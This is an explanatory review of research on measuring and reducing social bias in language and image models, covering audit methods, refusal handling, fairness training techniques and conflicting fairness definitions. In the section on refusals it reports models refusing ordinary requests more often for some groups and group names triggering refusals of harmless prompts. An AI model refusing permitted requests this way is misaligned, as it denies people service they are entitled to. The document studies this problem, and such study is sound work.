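In a second experiment, a Mistral model had to say which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and which was an assistant. The only clue was that Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe did not like travelling. At the lower temperature, the model chose Elena as the manager in 50% of its answers and Philippe in 26%, and the rest were unclear. At the higher temperature, the figures were 26% and 28%, or 13 and 14 answers out of 50, so Elena's lead disappeared rather than clearly reversing. The explanations varied too. One answer described birdwatching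 as a hobby that people can pursue locally, and another said that it often requires travel.

### Scoring tools

Scoring tools can disagree even about identical text. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models how they would feel about, for example, working with or renting a room to an American or North Korean who had a current or past mental health condition. The researchers scored the answers with seven tools: two word lists, a classifier trained to detect toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges.

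On one word list, Bias-Lexicon, the average bias score of answers about North Koreans was 2.16 times that of answers about Americans. On another, HurtLex, the ratio was only 0.79, which makes it look as if the model treated Americans worse. HurtLex matched words such as "disorder" and "political" in 85% to 90% of all the answers, so it mostly measured the subject of the conversation. A Mistral model acting as judge flagged answers about North Koreans almost five times as often as those about Americans, while two Gemma models flagged nearly every answer and found hardly any difference.

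Toxicity tests have a similar problem. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) changed the task in four safety benchmarks to summarizing the harmful text. This raised the rate of harmful output for all five models on two benchmarks, but lowered it sharply for two models on a third. They also had GPT-4o rewrite prompts in the vocabulary of finance, sport, social media or chemical engineering. A widely used toxicity classifier then flagged fewer responses. The rewriting may have softened some prompts, although a second model rated most of the rewrites as faithful. The models tested were old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

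### Refusals that audits leave out

Many audits discard refusals before scoring because a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request" contains almost nothing to score. This can hide a form of unequal treatment called selective refusal, in which a model refuses requests about some groups more often than others.

In the experiment by Kashif and colleagues, Gemma and Mistral never refused, but Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of prompts, which asked what should be done in situations such as housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. An audit that dropped refusals would miss this difference.

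Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem. Most of the tools scored polite refusals as unbiased text, so the group that Llama refused more often gained more clean scores. The Bias-Lexicon ratio fell from 2.16 to 1.95. The HurtLex ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.18, but only because its software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on its list of hurtful words. Without that entry, the ratio was 0.77.

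A better scoring tool would not fix this, because each tool examines one response at a time, and a single refusal cannot show that the model refuses another group less often. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend that audits report each group's refusal rate separately from the scores of the completed answers. Refusals can also be miscounted. The original search pattern did not match twenty of Llama's refusals because they used a curly apostrophe. Without the correction, the ratio in the second set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

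These results come from one small model and two nationalities. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) gave models 800 harmful requests about each of 41 groups, such as a request for an essay on why members of the group don't deserve good jobs. Among religious groups, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least protected. GPT-4o's refusal rates did not differ significantly between genders, but the other models refused requests to attack transgender people more often than requests to attack other men and women.

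A high refusal rate means different things in the two studies. A refusal protects the group when the request is abusive, but denies a service to someone who wants ordinary advice. A safety filter that reacts to the name of a group can do both. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that words for a group can trigger refusals even in harmless prompts.

According to that audit, raw refusal rates can also exaggerate the differences between groups, because some groups appear more often in the toxic parts of a benchmark. After adjustment for this, the gaps reached only 1.16% in Llama 3 8B and 2.16% in Teuken. This problem doesn't affect the other two experiments, which used the same requests for every group.

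### When the model changes after the audit

An audit can also go out of date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. Each model received a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and name, which signalled gender and origin. The universities were either Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua or less prestigious ones in the same three countries.

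The main effect was a preference for elite universities. Education is not a protected attribute, and Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair. It was useful because it was large enough to track. Facchini measured it with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the amounts:

d = (average for elite graduates − average for the others) / standard deviation

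Of the models from September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Its preference for elite graduates had shrunk from d = 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. Its preference for French over White American names had fallen from 0.30 to zero. Five weeks later, the preference for elite graduates was almost unchanged at 0.38.

A joint test of all nine measured effects gave p = 0.005, so GPT-4.1's overall pattern of effects very probably changed. But no single effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests when Facchini treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of requests, as the independent observations. This stricter method is appropriate because the requests reuse the same few names. The cause of the change is unknown because the 2025 records don't show which version of the model answered.

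Some models changed much faster. Claude Fable 5.1's elite preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, so it is unclear how much of the change was ordinary variation between runs.

Bias can take a different form when a company replaces a model. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others and gave the ones it funded about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor funded elite graduates 33 points more often but gave the ones it funded only €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would report that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds.

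The choice of statistic can reverse an audit's result, as it does for Mistral's models. The gap in euros was slightly smaller for the new model than for the old one (€19,691 against €24,084), but the difference could be due to chance. Cohen's d, which measures the gap relative to the spread of the amounts, more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the new model's amounts varied much less. An auditor who used the gap in euros could therefore report no clear change, while one who used Cohen's d on the same data could report a much stronger bias.

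Facchini concludes that audit evidence expires, and that the provider decides when. An audit describes how the system behind a model's name responded on a certain date. The provider can later change its filters, default settings or infrastructure, or put another model behind the name. In October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in its changelog, but the responses did not show it. OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months' notice before retiring models of the kind in the study, and each gave three months. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that the model would stay the same. New York City, by comparison, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

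Someone who relied on the 2025 audit would still have been right about the direction of two effects, though wrong about their size or form. Every model favoured elite graduates in all 16 runs of the main pitch, and every model gave women slightly more than men. Facchini advises testing several successive models from a provider, recording which version produced each response, and repeating the audit whenever the provider announces a change. An organization that runs an open model on its own computers has more control because it decides when to replace the model.

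### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that every claim about a model's fairness come with a Fairness Card, a short standard report on how the developers or researchers tested it. The card covers:

- the model's version, and any differences between the bare model and the product people use
- the intended uses, and uses for which the test gives no evidence
- the harms and groups tested, including combinations such as Muslim women
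- the exact prompts, sampling settings and treatment of refusals
- the scoring tools and the threshold for a problem
- any steps taken to reduce bias, and their side effects
- plans for monitoring the model after release.

The card for the Qwen experiment lists the 320 prompts by family, the scoring rules and the 5% threshold. It also gives a separate verdict for each family, with three of the four flagged. These details help a reader see why another auditor got a different answer, but current reports often omit them. The GPT-5 report mentions a test on BBQ, the question-answering benchmark, while DeepSeek's report on its third model has little or no explicit discussion of bias.

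Vladimirova and colleagues argue that without a reliable measurement, nobody can tell whether a change to the data worked. They are responding to the objection that fairness problems come from data, training and product decisions, so developers should work on those instead of on paperwork. Their own experiment supports their argument, because a developer who tested a new version only with HR memos could miss a large improvement or deterioration in stories.

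Other critics fear that companies will fill in the cards and change nothing, or use them to make a contested definition of fairness look objective. The cards standardize what people disclose without prescribing a definition of fairness, so they address the second concern better than the first. A company could still try many prompt families and publish results only for the most flattering ones. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend keeping the same prompt families across versions and reporting the worst result for any group.

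Each organization should probably choose its own standard of fairness, since the right standard seems to depend on the setting. But a hospital or a bank still needs to know the conditions under which a developer tested the model to tell whether the results apply to it.

Vladimirova and colleagues doubt that fairness will improve by itself as developers make models safer and better at following human preferences. They argue that such training usually improves the average response, and a better average can hide a wider gap between groups. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) offers some supporting evidence. Across 24 reward models, the score on a standard quality benchmark had almost no correlation with the size of their gender bias (−0.09) or with how well they avoided stereotypes (0.14).

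The argument for a special fairness report is that fairness tests compare groups, so a small shift for one group can make equal treatment unequal even when the model's average performance stays the same. This is the reply to the last objection, that fairness needs no special report because all tests of generative models are sensitive to wording. Vladimirova and colleagues say they would consider the cards less urgent if large studies found that verdicts stayed stable across prompts, scoring tools and refusals.

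### Do bias benchmarks measure bias?

A fully documented test can still measure the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that asks a model to predict, from details such as race, gender and education, whether a person earns more than $50,000. The benchmark counts any difference between groups as unfairness. Since real incomes are unequal, a model with more knowledge of the world may score worse. On BBQ, a wrong answer may come from poor reasoning rather than bias.

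Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same thing ranked the models in the same order. Bias benchmarks often agreed only weakly, and some pairs gave nearly unrelated or opposite rankings. Tests of racial and gender bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than two tests of gender bias from different benchmarks. BBQ accuracy, which is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, gave rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests.

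Bias may be several different problems, and a model can improve on one without improving on another, as Desai and colleagues point out. Weak agreement between benchmarks therefore does not prove that they are bad. But if bias is several problems, no single benchmark can support a general claim that a model is unbiased.

Benchmark scores may not predict bias in realistic tasks. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared standard tests of gender and occupation with three writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three standard measures. It was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of measure and writing task, while picking a model at random would have identified the least biased one about three times. Results also differed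 between the writing tasks, so a realistic test of stories may not predict bias in language exercises. The study covered only seven models, which are now old.

In newer models, too, biased associations don't always lead to biased decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some common and some suggesting an elite background. When forced to estimate status from the surname alone, seven models linked elite surnames with high status significantly more than common ones. The models then scored applications for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. The surname had a negligible effect on the scores of five models, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames.

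The strength of a model's association hardly predicted its decisions (r = 0.20). With only eight models, that estimate is very imprecise, and the true relationship could be stronger. The applications also contained clear evidence about each candidate, which made surnames less useful for deciding. Still, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, yet surnames had almost no effect on its decisions, so an association test alone would have been misleading.

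The main argument for standard tests is that they let people compare models on the same questions. Desai and colleagues found that their rankings on ten benchmarks largely matched those of HELM, a large collection of earlier test results, with an average correlation of 0.74, although the two sets of results had only three models in common. On four other benchmarks, where small differences in answer format affected the scores, the correlation was 0.25.

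The design of a test also affects how well its results carry over to similar tests. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined pairs of similar bias benchmarks. When the tests compared groups directly, the results from each pair correlated positively for gender, race and religion. The correlation was significant in only a few cases when the tests assessed each group separately, partly because the scores were low and close together.

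Standard tests are therefore better for comparing models on one defined task than for predicting harm in another. An employer choosing a model to screen applicants would learn more from paired applications for its own jobs than from a BBQ score. A fixed test can also show when a system has changed. Because Facchini had saved the exact prompts from 2025, a change in wording could not explain why GPT-4.1 gave different results a year later.

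## Training language models under fairness constraints

Once a test has found a bias, developers can try to train it away by changing either the training data or the learning procedure.

### Changing the data

Developers can remove abusive or stereotyped text from the training data. They can balance the data, for example by adding examples until female engineers appear as often as male ones. They can also add copies of sentences with the gendered or racial terms swapped.

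Filtering training data can also introduce bias. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that automatic quality filters disproportionately classify text in non-standard language varieties as low-quality and remove it. Models are then trained on less writing by people who use those varieties, and tend to work less well for them.

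*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports on small Llama and Qwen models trained further on text with balanced or swapped gender terms. They did better than the original models on several bias benchmarks, but in several cases the gains shrank or disappeared against stricter baselines. The effect was clearer in a simple test of gender and occupation, where the largest model lost almost all of its bias toward men in sentences about stereotypically male jobs.

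A model trained on balanced data can still be biased, because developers can balance only the features they measure. Including equal numbers of male and female engineers does little if the text calls the men brilliant and the women hard-working. Associations learned in pretraining can also persist, since later training uses far less text.

Training a model on appropriate examples can still make it behave inappropriately in other contexts. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, so checking examples one by one would not have revealed the problem. After training, the models gave answers that conflicted with gender equality in 29.2% to 51.1% of tests in another context, compared with 0.6% to 3.4% before. Those tests targeted contexts in which the learned behaviour was inappropriate, so ordinary data would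 probably do less damage.

### How FARO limits gaps between groups

In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) build a fairness requirement into training. Their method, FARO, applies it to the reward model, whose scores for answers guide the language model's training.

A reward model learns from prompts with two answers, one of which a person preferred. Write x for the prompt, y₁ for the preferred answer, y₂ for the rejected one, and r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives an answer. The probability it assigns to the person's actual choice is

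p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, p is 0.73. Ordinary training minimizes the preference loss L, the average of −log p over all pairs. The loss is small when the reward model confidently ranks answers as people did.

FARO adds a limit on the gaps between groups. Let qᵢ be the average of p over the pairs that belong to group i. Under demographic parity, each group's average must stay within a tolerance γ of the average for a reference group:

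|q₁ − qᵢ| ≤ γ

With nine groups, using a reference group reduces the number of comparisons FARO needs from 36 to 8. However, two groups on opposite sides of the reference group can differ by as much as 2γ.

FARO changes the other two fairness definitions. For equalized odds, it compares the groups separately on pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly, so it doesn't use an independent true outcome. For what Choi and colleagues call counterfactual fairness, it compares groups among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. This comparison needs no causal model, but it doesn't meet the original definition's requirement to estimate how the same person would fare with a different protected attribute.

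To reduce the loss and respect the limits together, FARO uses a Lagrangian, a standard way of turning limits into penalties:

min over φ, max over λ ≥ 0: L(φ) + λ₁C₁(φ) + λ₂C₂(φ) + …

Here φ stands for the reward model's weights, each C is a gap minus its tolerance, and each λ is the penalty on that gap. The penalties are learned in repeated rounds:

1. Set every penalty to zero and train the reward model.
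2. Measure the gaps. Raise the penalty on any gap that exceeds its tolerance, in proportion to the excess, and lower the others, though never below zero.
3. Train the reward model again with the new penalties, and return to step 2.
4. After the last round, average the weights from all the rounds.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and the measured gap is 0.08. With a step size of 10, the excess of 0.06 raises the penalty from 0 to 0.6. In the next round, narrowing the gap by 0.01 lowers the training objective as much as reducing the preference loss by 0.006.

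FARO uses the probability p instead of a count of correct rankings because training adjusts the weights in tiny steps, and a tiny step rarely flips a ranking. If the preferred answer's lead grows from 0.1 to 0.2, the ranking is correct both times, so the count does not change. But the probability rises from 0.525 to 0.550, which shows that the step was in the right direction.

For yes/no rankings, the gap in probabilities can be smaller than the true gap, although Choi and colleagues state that it is an upper bound. If p were 0.51 for every pair in one group and 0.49 for every pair in another, the gap in probabilities would be only 0.02, but the reward model would rank every pair correctly in the first group and none in the second.

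### Does a fair reward produce a fair model?

The reward model matters because of its effect on the final language model. In the usual form of this training, the best possible final model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the language model before this stage and β controls how closely the final model must stick to it. A large β preserves the model's abilities along with its biases, while a small β lets the reward dominate.

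Choi and colleagues offer a proof that fairness passes from the reward model to the final model. According to their theorem, the gap between groups in a model trained with FARO's reward is no larger than in one trained with an ordinary reward, apart from a small error term. They start from the fact that a higher reward makes an answer more likely, and infer that smaller group gaps in the reward must lead to smaller group gaps in the final model.

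This inference is doubtful because the two gaps can measure different things. A reward model can predict preferences equally accurately for two groups and still treat them unequally if the preferences are prejudiced. Suppose human raters preferred cautious answers when women asked about negotiating a salary, and ambitious answers when men asked. An ordinary reward model might predict these preferences correctly for 80% of the men's pairs but only 60% of the women's. FARO could raise the women's figure to 80%. The reward model would then be fair by FARO's measure, but it would steer women towards caution more reliably than before.

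The reward model itself also has a guarantee, which is weakest for small groups. Part of its margin of error shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving that part takes four times as many examples from that group. The proof also assumes convexity, which neural networks generally lack. Convexity means roughly that averaging several sets of weights gives a result at least as good as the average of their results.

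The experimental results are encouraging but indirect. Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of human preferences grouped by demographic attributes, and tested them on BBQ. These are the bias scores on ambiguous questions, where 0 means no lean towards stereotypes:

| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | "Counterfactual" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
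| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Gemma's bias score fell by more than half under demographic parity, while its accuracy on the same questions fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%. Across all nine combinations, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.3 to +4.4 percentage points, so lowering bias did not reduce accuracy much.

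Equalized odds reduced bias the least on BBQ but did best for Gemma on a toxicity test. In that test, the language model wrote ten answers and the reward model picked one. Gemma's picked answers were on average 19% as toxic as its answers without this selection, compared with 93% for Phi-3-Mini.

All three models are small by current standards. Both tests used the reward model to choose between answers. On BBQ, it scored the options, and the highest-scoring one counted as the answer. The tests therefore don't show how a language model behaves after training with the fair reward, which is what the theorem is about. The BBQ comparison also didn't include a reward model trained on PRISM without fairness limits, so some of the improvement may have come from PRISM, or simply from using a reward model to answer.

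### Rewarding the least biased answer

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) reward a language model directly for less biased text and compare three ways of doing so. They set no limit on the gap between groups.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses fixed pairs of good and bad answers and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. Training is stable, but the model never learns from answers it generates itself. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model generates an answer, a reward model scores it, and a separate network called a critic estimates the expected score. Answers that score above the estimate become more likely. Estimating this score is hard when no single answer is correct, and in this experiment the critic's error fell only from 0.251 to 0.213.

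Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score compared with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / standard deviation of all r

Suppose a hostile prompt produces four answers with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, on a scale where 1 is best. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training can still move the model towards the least bad answer, even though all four are bad. But scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92 give the same advantages, so training responds just as strongly to differences that may only be noise in the reward model.

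Reddy and colleagues tested the methods on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and no earlier training against bias. They used about 21,000 prompts and groups of four answers.

| Measure | Original | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on BOLD, prompts about social groups | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Correct answers to ambiguous BBQ questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
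| Correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO halved toxicity on BOLD without reducing the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA. The BBQ result was much weaker. The GRPO model scored slightly below the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers, though it reached 37.8% with groups of eight answers.

The BBQ test was also not fully independent of the training. Reddy and colleagues built their reward model from 2,930 sentences that three commercial language models had ranked by bias, and some of those sentences came from BBQ. The training prompts included 999 questions from another benchmark that were similar to BBQ's, and the right answer to all of them was "Can't be determined".

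The BBQ sentences in the reward model do not seem to have mattered much. When Reddy and colleagues used someone else's reward model, based on human ratings of stereotypes, BBQ accuracy was almost the same, at 31.0%. The improvement on BBQ did not carry over to Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, where GRPO again reduced toxicity but BBQ accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.2%.

Some of the less biased answers change the subject, and a reward model that scores only bias does not distinguish these from thoughtful answers. Given the comment "We have a jihadist in the WH", the GRPO model replied that it had a friend who used to be in the US Army. When a prompt asked it to fill a blank with "he/she", it wrote "the activist" instead. Reddy and colleagues consider this substitution desirable because the instruction assumed that everyone is either a man or a woman, but a user might see it as a failure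 to follow instructions.

### Training without group labels

FARO needs to know which group each example belongs to, and such labels are expensive or unavailable for much of the data. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, do without them. For each question, GPT-4o writes a sound chain of reasoning. It then rewrites the chain to reach the wrong answer through a named shortcut, such as assuming that a doctor is male. Let ΔS be the margin by which the model in training favours the sound version. C2PO minimizes

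λ × (−log σ(ΔS)) + (1 − λ) × max(0, δ − ΔS)²

The logarithmic term is the usual preference loss, which becomes small once the model clearly favours the sound version. The squared term continues to widen the margin until it reaches a set value δ.

A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with C2PO answered 97.5% of BBQ questions correctly, compared with 50.4% after DPO. Many of its 15,388 training examples came from BBQ and a similar benchmark, though Feng and colleagues kept the test questions separate. On WinoBias, a test of gender and occupation that was not in the training data, accuracy stayed near 50% for C2PO and every method they compared it with. The model may have learned to handle BBQ-style questions more than to avoid stereotypes in general. C2PO also requires someone to name the shortcuts in advance, so it is unlikely to remove a stereotype nobody has thought of.

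### Why fairness definitions conflict

No training method can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose a system screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The base rate, the share who are qualified, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The system satisfies equalized odds because it accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
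|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Qualified and accepted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 50 | 80 |
| Total accepted | 450 | 240 |
| Precision: share of accepted applicants who are qualified | 400 / 450 = 89% | 160 / 240 = 67% |

Acceptance is weaker evidence that someone is qualified in group B, because a third of those accepted from that group are unqualified. The system also violates demographic parity, because it accepts 45% of group A and 24% of group B.

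The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let b be the base rate, t the share of qualified applicants accepted (the true-positive rate) and f the share of unqualified applicants accepted (the false-positive rate). Then

precision = t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b))

If a system accepts the same nonzero share of qualified applicants from both groups, and the same nonzero share of unqualified ones, its precision will be higher for the group with the higher base rate. To raise group B's precision to 89% while still accepting 80% of its qualified applicants, the system would have to cut B's false-positive rate to 2.5%. Unqualified people in group A would then be four times as likely to be accepted as those in group B. Choi and colleagues cite 2017 work by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on such conflicts.

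For generative models, this conflict arises when they make or inform decisions about real people, such as which applicants to interview or which borrowers will repay. It doesn't arise for BBQ's ambiguous questions, because "unknown" is the correct answer for every group, or for stories, which have no true outcome. FARO's ranking task also avoids it, because the answer people preferred is by definition the correct one in every pair and there is no base rate to differ. A bank that used the resulting model to assess loans would face the conflict again.

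Defenders of constrained training reply that exact equality is the wrong goal. Choi and colleagues accept that exact equality is often impossible and ask for small gaps between groups instead. If the system in the example could reduce group B's false-positive rate to 5% and still accept 80% of its qualified applicants, B's precision would rise to 80%. The groups would then differ by 5 points in false positives and 9 in precision, so a tolerance of 10 points would allow both. But reducing B's errors this way requires better information about its applicants, which a training penalty alone cannot supply.

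Choi and colleagues also propose that developers vary the tolerances and plot error against unfairness. The best available compromises form a Pareto frontier, where reducing one means increasing the other. They prove that such a frontier exists, but not that any point on it is acceptable. The plot shows the trade-off, but someone still has to decide which compromise to accept, if any.

### When training overshoots

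Ordinary preference training also changes how models treat different groups, and may sometimes change it too much. The most direct evidence comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), which covers hiring decisions by 29 models in 177 occupations. The models favoured women and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones. These patterns were weak in models that had only been pretrained. Alignment, which trains a model to fit human preferences and values, strengthened them.

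Alignment seems to have led models to give candidates from marginalized groups more credit for the same qualifications, but also to mark them down more when the application contained little evidence of ability. Disabled candidates got the smallest bonus and the largest penalty.

Other results fit this explanation without proving it. In the automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. They suggest overcorrection in safety training as a possible cause but say they have no direct evidence for it.

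The direction of bias can also depend on the wording of a job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that when the advertisement used inclusive language, most of the models scored non-White candidates higher than White ones, by up to 2.03 points for Gemma 3. When it used language about "cultural fit", Mistral scored non-White candidates 1.27 points lower. People disagree about whether an advantage for a historically disadvantaged group is a bias or a correction. According to the paper, a gap in either direction may be a problem under US employment rules.

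### Associations that survive alignment

Preference training can also hide a bias without removing the underlying association. Raters mark down an answer that calls women bad at science, so a model can learn to avoid such statements but still link science with men when the question is less direct.

A common way to look for these hidden links is a word-association test that Bai and colleagues adapted from psychology. The model receives a mixed list of words about careers and families, and has to put a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" next to each. The score is

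(share of career words paired with a man) + (share of family words paired with a woman) − 1

If a model pairs six of seven career words with Ben and five of seven family words with Julia, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. A score of 0 means the model leans neither way, and 1 means every word follows the stereotype.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. When the model was asked directly whether "black" was related to negative words, guilt or weapons, biased answers fell from 49.6% before alignment to 8.1% afterwards. When it had to match "black" and "white" with such words, it followed the stereotype 64.1% of the time before alignment and 91.4% afterwards. A neutral result would be 50%.

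Sun and colleagues found signs that the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours when the context was unclear, and they argue that it therefore failed to activate the safeguards it had learned for race. This also makes the result harder to interpret, because linking the colour black with negative words need not reflect a belief about Black people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, stereotyped matches fell to 38.5%, below the neutral level. The study shows that alignment can act on some wordings and miss others, but it is weaker evidence that alignment makes models more prejudiced against Black people.

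*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) avoids such double meanings by rewriting BBQ questions so that a detail hints at the group, for instance "Person A has wrinkles" instead of "the old man". It keeps only hints that people reliably recognized. Across eight open-weight models, the average bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 0.05 with explicit labels to 0.31 with hints. Irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, had no such effect. Hints about caste produced the highest score, 0.60.

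The three closed models did much better. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.10 with hints, GPT-5-mini 0.09 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.03. GPT-5-mini often named a person when it should have answered "unknown", but its choices did not lean strongly towards the stereotype. Alignment therefore does not inevitably produce hidden associations. The study has no unaligned models for comparison, so it can't show whether alignment caused the gap in the open-weight models.

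Vedula and colleagues also report overcorrection when a question names a person's region and contains the evidence needed to answer. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.50 on such questions, which would indicate a strong lean against stereotypes. But the mix of questions probably explains much of that score, because the model's average accuracy across the six subjects was 97%, so it cannot have made enough mistakes about region to score −0.50 on an evenly balanced set.

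Step-by-step reasoning before an answer reduces the hidden bias in some models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-association test on 15 stereotypes:

| Models | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
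| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the same model was tested with reasoning on and off. The OpenAI figures come from two different models, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the drop. The change was too small to be significant for Gemini and Llama.

Newer studies have extended the test to other groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias in seven models' answers to direct questions. But in word association, most of the models paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

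In November 2026, Oldenhof and colleagues published a test of how language models respond to Straattaal, a Dutch street slang with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. The models consistently associated it with people from a migration background, and larger and newer models did so more strongly. The association was not hidden, since the models also made it when asked openly to rate the slang, much as 83 Dutch speakers did. It is also partly accurate, because the slang emerged in migrant communities.

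Oldenhof and colleagues also question the word "implicit". In people, it refers to automatic reactions, which psychologists measure by response speed. In a language model, the implicit and explicit tests are both written prompts, so they may differ only in how a researcher asks the question. A gap between them shows that training did not generalize from one kind of question to another, not that the model has an unconscious attitude.

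Models can also give biased answers to direct questions. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Redirected, Not Removed* that aligned models resist stereotypes in explicit tasks but reproduce them in implicit ones. However, when the seven models they tested had to choose between people from different groups for a role or resource, the models refused only 16% of the time, and 98% of their choices followed the stereotype. The study's evidence on refusals is more convincing. In fill-in-the-blank questions about race, models refused 13.6% of prompts with negative descriptions but only 3.4% of those with positive ones. Models trained to avoid insults may still favor privileged groups when assigning positive traits.

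Whether these associations affect decisions seems to depend on the case. In the Chilean surname experiment, the associations had almost no connection to the decisions. However, Oldenhof and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bui and colleagues in which negative associations with German dialects affected simulated hiring.

Fairness training aimed at such associations can also fail when texts are presented to the model in a different format. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested how models judged the writers of tweets with the same meaning in standard American English and African-American Vernacular English. Training for counterfactual fairness reduced the average gap for some stereotypes when the tweets were presented one at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when both versions were presented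 together. The training might therefore help an employer that uses such a model to rate cover letters one by one, but not one that uses it to choose between two letters.

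## Measuring and changing who appears in generated images

Developers treat bias in images much as they treat bias in text. They count who appears, then try to change the count. With images, both steps depend on software that estimates a person's gender or race from a generated face. Someone also has to decide what the count should be.

### How an image audit works

An auditor writes prompts that don't mention gender or race, such as "a photo of a nurse", and generates many images from each. Software labels the apparent gender or race of each face. The auditor then compares each group's share of the faces with a reference, usually equal shares or workforce statistics.

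Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used this design to compare four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. They wrote five prompts for each of 20 occupations and generated 20 images per prompt with each model. This made 8,000 images, or 100 for every combination of model and occupation. The margin of error for 100 images is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 9.8 percentage points

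so the audit could detect a large imbalance in one occupation but could not distinguish 45% from 50%.

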